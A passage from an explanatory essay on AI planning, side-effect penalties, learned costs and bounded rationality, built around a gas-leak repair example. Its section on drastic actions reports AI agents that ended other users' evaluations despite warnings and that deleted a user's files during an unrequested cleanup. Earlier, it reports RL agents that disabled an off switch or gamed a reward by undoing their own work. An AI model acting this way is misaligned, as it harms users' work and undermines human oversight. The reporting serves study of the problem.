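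Pozanco and colleagues also describe a simpler version that would catch this. It adds ω to an action's cost for every fact the action moves away from its initial value, and doesn't subtract it if a later action restores the fact. They treat the resulting overcount as an inaccuracy. In the gas leak example, the overcount would help, because the evacuation would still cost more than the request even after everyone had gone home.

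The simpler version is also much faster than the exact one. Pozanco and colleagues tested both on 1,847 benchmark tasks, allowing half an hour per task. An optimal planner solved 948 tasks when it considered only action costs. With ω = 1, it solved 893 using the simpler version and 123 using the exact one, which has to check every fact at the end of the plan.

In most of the tasks that allowed a comparison, the cheapest plan was no more disruptive than the plan that took disruption into account. In a task about satellites, however, the cheapest plan cost 9 and changed eight facts, while another cost 12 and changed only three. These results probably understate the problem, since a benchmark that models few facts beyond those the task needs leaves little room for side effects.

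### Counting changes or counting harm

A plan with fewer side effects is not always less harmful. Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot truck that has to reach a factory. The truck leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares.

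Ordinary planning produced 17 side effects and blocked all three of the animals' goals. Minimising side effects reduced their number to 13 but still blocked all three goals. Minimising the number of blocked goals left only one blocked, but took 38 seconds, compared with half a second for ordinary planning. In a task from another domain, minimising side effects cut their number from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable.

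To protect other agents' goals, the planner needs a list of goals they might have next, each with a weight. It then minimises the total weight of the goals that its plan makes unachievable. If each weight is the probability that the next agent to act will have that goal, this minimises the chance of getting in that agent's way.

This approach measures only what others can do once the plan is finished. A resident who wants to cook dinner can still do so after the all clear, so a temporary evacuation blocks no goals. Klassen and colleagues mention a variant that would also count goals that become more costly to achieve. It would include some of the residents' trouble, such as the walk back upstairs, but not the hour they had already lost.

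### Penalties on wanted change

People use planners because they want something changed, and a classical planner can still make that change when changes are penalized. Every valid plan must achieve the goal, so every plan for the gas leak incurs the same penalty for stopping it, and that penalty can't affect the ranking. Klassen and colleagues avoid the penalty altogether by not counting changes that the goal requires.

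The reply is weaker in reinforcement learning, where an agent can usually give up on its task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward, equal to the size of the change times a weight β. If the penalty is larger than the reward for success, the best policy may be to do nothing. In the paper's examples, an agent crossing a room should walk around a vase rather than break it, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs.

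They propose choosing β so that the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large gain from making the omelette. Suppose both changes have size 1, the shortcut is worth 2 and the omelette is worth 50. Any β between 2 and 50 gives the right behaviour in both cases. But if the shortcut were worth 60, no single β would protect the vase and still allow the omelette.

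Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one that performed best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see. A designer who could write down such a measure for a real task would need the penalty less.

The penalty also requires a baseline state to compare with the current one. In one test, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person while the agent walked to a goal square. When the baseline was the starting state, some versions of the agent took the sushi off the belt. This was because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change, and the penalty applied equally to changes the agent caused and changes it merely allowed.

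Measuring changes against a baseline in which the agent does nothing solved that problem but gave the agent a reason to undo its own work. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Several versions took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counted as a change for as long as it stayed intact.

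Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one moment, so the agent is penalized for a change only once. They note that doing nothing can be a poor baseline. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty. Similarly, if the leak would otherwise blow up the building, an empty building would hardly count as a side effect.

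One can also penalise only the loss of options, so that an agent is penalised for making states harder to reach but not for making them easier to reach. This leaves more room for desirable change. In one experiment, though, agents with this kind of penalty and the do-nothing baseline disabled an off switch that would have stopped them before they reached their goal. Agents penalised for changes in either direction did not disable the switch.

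*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) shows that an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay should, until then, retain the ability to pursue many plausible objectives. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found that an agent avoided many side effects when it preserved its ability to pursue even a single, randomly generated objective.

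*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced the fixed weight with one that adjusts during use and guarantees limits on how often violations occur. This makes the weight easier to choose, but someone must still decide what counts as a violation.

### Where costs come from

If general penalties can't replace a list of costs, people have to supply one, and they may not be able to do this well. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested how people without AI expertise handle goals and numerical rewards. A negative reward for an action works like an action cost.

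The main study had 30 participants, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. Its three tasks involved a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. Half the participants watched videos of the desired behaviour and then specified it twice, once by ticking the facts that should hold at the end and once by filling in a table of points, which could award, for example, 50 points for ending the task with the robot holding the suitcase. The other half saw a goal or table of points that was already filled in and chose which of three videos matched it.

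| Test | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying behaviour, main study | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Specifying behaviour, clearer videos | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Specifying behaviour, points for facts only | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Predicting behaviour | 93.3% | 91.1% |

Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier to specify correctly than rewards, but goals scored lower in the main study. Many participants ticked facts that were true for only part of the video, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. In a follow-up with videos that highlighted which facts became false, the gap disappeared. Goals scored slightly higher there, but with only five participants, that lead means little. The main study's low score for goals seems to reflect a misunderstanding of what a goal is rather than a special talent for writing rewards.

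Participants still preferred goals. In the specification task, 87 per cent found goals easier to specify than rewards. On a scale from 0 to 20, they rated the workload at 9.4 for goals and 12.7 for rewards. Writing rewards also took them about 1.8 times as long. They tended to specify too much, although the researchers had expected them to specify too little.

These results are only mildly encouraging for anyone who has to write a cost function. The participants were copying behaviour they had just seen, and the screen listed the six or seven facts that mattered, so nobody had to think of a burden that was missing from the list. The gas company failed to do that, and the study does not measure how often people would make the same mistake.

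### Learning costs from example plans

Another option is to infer costs from what experienced people do. Morales and colleagues take a set of tasks, with a plan someone used for each, and look for action costs that make all these plans optimal.

Such costs may not exist. Suppose one driver travels from town X to town Y by way of Z, and another travels from X to Z by way of Y. For both plans to be optimal, the costs must satisfy

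c(X to Z) + c(Z to Y) ≤ c(X to Y)
c(X to Y) + c(Y to Z) ≤ c(X to Z).

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives c(Z to Y) + c(Y to Z) ≤ 0, which is impossible when every cost is positive. Morales and colleagues therefore settle for making as many of the example plans optimal as possible.

A plan with a redundant action, such as plan D, is never optimal when every action has a positive cost, because removing the redundant action always lowers the plan's total cost.

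The method can also adjust existing costs as little as possible. Suppose the gas company starts with its table of crew minutes and has a record of an experienced crew using plan A. Raising the alarm's cost from 1 to 2 makes plan A optimal, but tied with plan C. To make plan A the only optimal plan, the company can raise the alarm's cost to 3, which brings plan C's total to 10.

The ranking is now right, but the new cost is a poor measure of how bad an evacuation is. The gap between plans A and C is 1, compared with 58 when the residents' burden was counted in full. If asking fails 5 per cent of the time, a planner with the learned costs would evacuate the building to avoid any loss above 20, when the threshold should be 1,160. More examples could narrow the range of possible costs, especially cases where a crew accepted a long detour or some other cost to avoid an evacuation.

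Learned costs also reflect the preferences of whoever made the plans. Morales and colleagues suggest that a navigation tool could learn which routes drivers prefer. But if drivers don't mind using side streets, their routes won't show how residents feel about it. Likewise, if crews have always pressed the alarm to save time, a planner that learns from their records will learn to do the same.

Pozanco and colleagues propose extending the idea to side effects. Their current method assigns the same cost to every changed fact. In future work, they want to let users weight each fact separately, either directly or through example plans. An empty building could then add more to a plan's cost than a van parked in a different place.

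### Drastic actions by AI agents

Some language-model agents have completed their tasks by needlessly drastic means. Anthropic describes a case in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation that was running on a server and no longer producing useful results. The model ended it in a way that also took down all similar evaluations other users were running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

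This closely resembles plan C. The researcher wanted the evaluation to end and it did, so the result would pass a goal test, and other people bore the cost. But a cost left out of the ranking can't be the whole explanation, because the warnings had alerted the model to the danger.

Anthropic investigated this and other incidents and is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with early versions. It says the final version is greatly improved but still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

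A second case is closer to plan D, where the crew does something drastic that the task doesn't need. The developer Joey Kudish said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the model passed a wrong or incomplete file path to a second agent, which started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish recovered them from backups.

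This is one user's account, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had already reported a related tendency. In tests on programming tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though the rates were low for both. The Decoder reports that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but said they should not happen even when a user has turned off the protections. It adds that instructions to be especially persistent make the problem worse.

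Developers can measure this behaviour by scoring more than task completion. One of OpenAI's tests counts a run as a success only if the model completes a difficult task without overwriting data it should have left alone. GPT-5.6 Sol matched GPT-5.5 on this combined score, although it was slightly worse at avoiding overwrites. OpenAI says it trained the model to avoid them, having previously relied on cautious instructions in the prompt. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most research on side effects in language-model agents has dealt with evaluation rather than training.

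An agent can also ask before it acts, much as the crew can measure the gas before evacuating the building. If a deletion has a 1 per cent chance of destroying 1,000 minutes of work, the expected loss is 10 minutes. A question that takes the user one minute to answer is well worth asking if the answer would prevent that loss. But if the agent asked before every harmless step, the interruptions could easily take more time than they saved.

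## Does rationality require finding the best plan?

On the simplest view, a rational agent adopts the plan with the highest expected utility, because any other plan would give up value the agent could have had. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, calls this view simple plan-based decision theory and thinks most research on planning under uncertainty assumes it. He rejects the view but gives a good argument for part of it, that agents should choose whole plans rather than single actions.

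In his example, a truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. It can carry both at once, but the load may damage its springs. Suppose delivering the gold is worth 100 and the silver 60, each trip costs 10, and the expected damage from carrying both is 40. Taking both together is worth 110, taking only the gold 90, and taking only the silver 50. An agent that compares only these three actions will take both together, even though making two trips is worth 140. Taking the gold alone is a good first move only because it is part of a plan that also delivers the silver.

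### Why there may be no best plan

Suppose that stopping the gas leak is worth 100, because the gas could ignite. After subtracting costs, plan A (asking the occupants to leave) is worth 91, plan B (the detour) 84, plan C (the evacuation) 33 and plan D (asking, then evacuating) 31.

Plan A looks best only if longer plans are ignored. The crew could take the detour and then collect a parcel, an errand worth 10 after its own cost. This longer plan is worth 94, more than plan A, and it is still an alternative to plan A because the valve needs fixing only once. Carrying out plan A and then collecting the parcel is better still, at 101, and adding another worthwhile errand would improve on that.

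Pollock argues that one can nearly always construct a better plan than a given one by taking a rival plan and adding steps that achieve something else. So if it were rational to adopt a plan only when no competing plan is better, it would hardly ever be rational to adopt one.

Pollock argues against excluding unrelated errands from the comparison, because the two-trip plan for the gold and silver also combines two unrelated deliveries. The rule would therefore exclude the plan that the truck should follow.

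The additions would have to stop at a universal plan, which tells the agent what to do in every situation for the rest of its existence. But an agent that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no properties of the world would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, therefore separately claims that even if one could define an optimal plan, it would be unreasonable to require agents to find it.

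An agent can know that a plan is optimal without inspecting infinitely many plans, contrary to what Pollock says. The landmarks for the gas leak showed that no plan costs less than 9, without anyone listing the plans. One of Pollock's own puzzles is another example. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with a button that costs $2 to push and makes a robot arm try to remove the block. Each removal earns $100. The arm always succeeds with a clean block but only 10 per cent of the time with a greasy one, and each block has a 50 per cent chance of being greasy. The player has 300 turns.

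Pushing an untried button earns $55 on average and costs $2, for a gain of $53. No other push can be worth more, because a block that is still there after one attempt must be greasy. So the best plan is to push every button once, for an expected gain of $15,900. Pollock reports that people find this plan quickly, but none of the decision-theoretic planners he had surveyed could solve the puzzle.

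Pollock accepts that optimality makes sense in such "toy problems", where somebody has fixed the actions and values in advance. His argument concerns agents such as a planetary rover, which keeps discovering new dangers and opportunities. The claim that a search can never survey all the alternatives is much more plausible for these agents.

### Improving the plan one already has

Pollock proposes an alternative called locally global planning. The agent makes small plans for particular purposes and combines those it has adopted but not yet carried out into a master plan. It judges any change by its effect on the whole:

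value of change X = EV(M after X) − EV(M),

where M is the master plan and EV is its expected value. Making the change is rational if the result is positive. As with net benefit, a plan that costs more than its results are worth therefore fails, even if it is the only way to reach the goal.

Suppose the crew has no other plans and has thought only of plan C. Adopting it raises the value of the master plan from 0 to 33, so the crew may do so. Then someone suggests asking the occupants to step outside. If the crew adds this request to plan C, it gets plan D, which is worth 31, a loss of 2. If it instead drops plan C and adopts plan A, the value rises by 58. Pollock gives the similar case of a truck driver who learns of a cheaper petrol station. The driver can fill the tank only once, so he has to drop the old plan when he adopts the new one.

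Pollock holds that an agent should replace its plan as soon as it finds a better one. The agent was rational to adopt plan C but would not be rational to keep it after finding plan A. If the crew has already emptied the building, though, only the repair remains, and switching to plan A would save nothing.

Pollock hasn't built a planner that works this way. He assumes that the values of separate plans usually add up, and that an agent can detect and repair most exceptions with a reasonable amount of computation. He says it is still an open question whether an agent can do this efficiently. The rule also doesn't specify how long an agent should keep looking for improvements.

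### Good enough, by what measure?

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon describes an agent that sets an aspiration level, the lowest value it regards as satisfactory, and stops at the first option that reaches it. Simon calls this satisficing. Planning researchers also use the word for planners that accept any valid plan, but Simon's agent accepts an option only if its value is high enough. Someone selling a house might set the aspiration level at $15,000. An offer of one dollar would achieve the goal of selling the house but fall far short of that level.

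For the gas leak, the rules treat plan C differently:

| Rule | If the crew has found only plan C | When plan A appears |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any plan that stops the leak | accept it | no reason to switch |
| Satisfice with a threshold of 30 | accept it | no reason to switch |
| Satisfice with a threshold of 50 | keep looking | accept plan A |
| Locally global planning | accept it for now | switch to plan A |

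Simon compares the threshold to an extra constraint on the plan. Once a plan satisfies it, the agent doesn't have to check whether a better one exists. Chess players can save a lot of work by looking for a good move instead of the best one. Simon estimated that, in two middle-game positions, this kind of search reduced about 10²⁴ possible continuations to fewer than 100.

A seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both are above the threshold. One of Simon's answers is that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. If several acceptable offers arrive on the same day, the seller in his model takes the highest. Satisficing in this model is a rule for when to stop looking, and it doesn't recommend taking the lower of two available offers.

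Simon suggests that the threshold rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A crew that wants a plan worth 50 but finds only plan C would eventually lower its threshold to 33.

### When more searching isn't worth it

Doyle and Wellman (1990), in *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, distinguish two ways planning can be rational. Rationality of result concerns how efficiently the plan achieves its objectives, while rationality of process concerns how efficiently the planner uses effort to make the plan.

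Searching for a better plan can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose the crew has found plan B, which costs 16, and knows from the landmarks that no plan costs less than 9. Further search can save at most 7. If each minute of planning costs 1 in escaping gas and the search would take ten more minutes, the crew should leave now. Finding plan A, which costs 9, would bring the total to 19, compared with 16 for leaving now with plan B.

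If the crew has only plan C, further search could save up to 58. Suppose ten more minutes of search will find either plan A or nothing. The search is worth its cost of 10 if the chance of finding plan A is more than about 17 per cent. An anytime planner is useful here because the crew can interrupt it when the expected saving no longer justifies the wait.

Doyle and Wellman apply the same reasoning to contingency plans. Suppose that preparing for an evacuation costs 2 and improvising one would cost an extra 30. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of needing an evacuation is above 1 in 15. If occupants refuse to leave only 1 time in 100, the crew should not prepare.

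These calculations also take time, and the crew may not know the probabilities. Doyle and Wellman therefore recommend explicit calculation mainly for large decisions, such as whether to replan from scratch. For small ones, a planner can use simple rules that a separate analysis has already justified. For example, an optimal plan remains optimal if the only change is a new restriction that still allows it. If the road from C to B closes, the crew can keep plan A without replanning. The rule does not apply if a new road opens.

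### Plans as limits on deliberation

An agent can also save effort by not reopening decisions it has already made. Bratman, Israel and Pollack, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, propose an agent whose existing plans filter its options. (Martha Pollack is not the John Pollock discussed above.) If the agent plans to attend a meeting at one o'clock, it considers how to get there and normally ignores options that would make it miss the meeting. An override lets it reconsider the plan when something important enough comes up.

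Their example is Rosie, a repair robot that sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer display. When Rosie arrives, it finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Reconsidering the plan is clearly worthwhile, because turning the contrast up is much cheaper than fitting a new tube. In another version, the old tube is repairable. Rosie weighs repair against replacement and correctly decides that repair is slightly better, but the time spent deciding costs more than the better choice saves.

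In a third version, Rosie finds a slightly better spare tube on site but fits the one it brought without thinking further. This was the right thing to do if thinking would have displaced important work. Bratman and colleagues say that a slightly inferior action in such a case does not count against a well-designed agent.

No setting of the override avoids every mistake, because the more readily Rosie reconsiders, the more time it wastes but the fewer improvements it misses. A sensible override would depend on the stakes. The repair crew could ignore small differences between routes but always stop to think before emptying a building.

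This makes it important to check a plan before committing to it. Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, distinguish making a plan from forming an intention to carry it out. An agent may reject a plan because another is better, because it costs too much, or because it conflicts with other plans. An agent could reject Plan C for any of these reasons: Plan A is better, the evacuation may cost more than the repair is worth, and waiting for everyone to leave might make the crew miss another emergency.

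The check can't cover every possible alternative. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, gives the example of ordering from a restaurant menu with more than 400,000 possible combinations of food and drink. Diners usually use quick rules of thumb to settle on something reasonably good and compare it with a few alternatives. Thomason also notes that when planning time is short, it may be unclear what counts as an optimal plan. Once an agent commits to a plan, its intentions restrict later planning, so a poor choice can rule out good options.

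### How observers judge rationality

Some programs also use the cost of plans for goal recognition, which means estimating from an agent's actions which of several goals it is pursuing. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) describes a surveillance system that tries to predict which airport gate a passenger is heading for. Such systems often assume that people take the lowest-cost route to their goal, or something close to it.

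For each possible goal, a widely used method by Ramirez and Geffner finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that leaves out at least one of them. It assigns a higher probability to a goal when the observed actions add less cost.

If an action is wasteful for one goal, it may simply belong to another. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, imagine a cook who might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasteful if the cook wants eggs but sensible if the cook wants boiled potatoes. Heating the oven is wasteful for all three. They therefore judge an agent by the goal that makes its behaviour look best:

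rationality measure = the largest value, over all possible goals g, of c*(g) / c*(g, o).

Here c*(g) is the lowest cost of reaching g from the start, and c*(g, o) is the lowest cost of doing so by a plan that includes the observations o. A score of 1 means the behaviour fits an optimal plan for at least one goal. If an observer sees the repair crew drive from the depot to location C and the leak is the only possible goal, the score is 9/16, or about 0.56. If the crew might instead have a job at C, the score is 1.

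In one of Masters and Sardina's constructed examples, an agent moves across a grid towards one of three goals, then repeatedly walks in a circle back to the same point. The table gives the estimated probability of the leading goal.

| Visit to the point | Ramirez and Geffner's formula | Rationality measure | Masters and Sardina's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 1.00 | 98% |
| Second | 47% | 0.41 | 58% |
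| Third | 48% | 0.25 | 43% |
| Tenth | 48% | 0.07 | 34% |

The pointless circles make the older formula assign a higher probability to the leading goal, although they are no evidence of where the agent is going. Masters and Sardina prove that this happens whenever the observed behaviour becomes more wasteful by the same amount for every goal. Their formula moves the probabilities closer together as the rationality measure falls, until all three goals are almost equally likely.

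In a second example, the agent zigzags. The older formula, with a setting that sharpens its estimates, gives one goal a probability of 98 per cent and later gives another more than 99 per cent. The new formula's estimates at those points are 63 and 60 per cent.

These examples reveal a fault in the older formula, but a low score doesn't prove that an agent is irrational. As Masters and Sardina point out, the agent may be deceiving the observer or counting costs differently. Suppose the repair crew carries out plan C, and its only possible goal is to stop the leak. An observer who counts the residents' burden gives the crew a score of 9/67, or 0.13. One who counts only the crew's minutes gives it 1, because plan C takes the fewest minutes. The score also leaves out the effort of planning, so a crew that sensibly stopped searching at plan B still gets only 0.56.

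### The optimiser's reply

One can defend optimisation even for agents with limited time. On this view, an agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility after subtracting any utility lost to thinking. Satisficing or keeping to an existing plan is then rational when it is the best policy available. The economist George Stigler applied this approach to buying a used car, where the buyer keeps looking until the cost of further search equals its expected return.

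Simon's house seller shows how an optimal policy can take the form of satisficing. Suppose the seller has three days and receives one offer a day, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000. On the last day the seller must accept whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average, so the threshold on the second day is $15,000. With that threshold, the expected price from the second day onwards is about $16,667, which becomes the threshold on the first day. The seller should therefore refuse $15,000 on the first day and accept it on the second.

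To calculate these thresholds, the seller has to know how likely each offer is on every future day. Simon expects a seller without that knowledge to start with a high price, watch what people offer and adjust. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) concedes that adjustable thresholds might in the long run be equivalent to optimal choice with search costs included. But he objects to requiring the agent to calculate the optimum, because it would have to estimate the costs and returns of search in a situation already too complex for it. Calculating how long to calculate would also take time, so at some point the agent has to follow a rule it hasn't proved to be the best.

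The reply does weaken Pollock's claim that there may be no optimum. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can run only finitely many programs. If we fix the situations it may face, their probabilities and the value of each outcome, at least one program must have the highest expected utility. But a designer may be no more able to find such a program than the agent is to find the best plan.

The optimiser is therefore right about how to compare policies from the outside. Simon himself says that deciding which of two procedures is more rational usually requires a broader standard that covers both. But the optimiser's reply is much less useful to an agent that has to act now with incomplete information, which is the case that interests Simon and Pollock.

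In the gas-leak example, the two sides can agree about plan C. A crew that adopts it after a short search may be following the best policy available. But once someone has suggested plan A, comparing 91 with 33 takes almost no effort, so ignoring the suggestion could not be the best policy.
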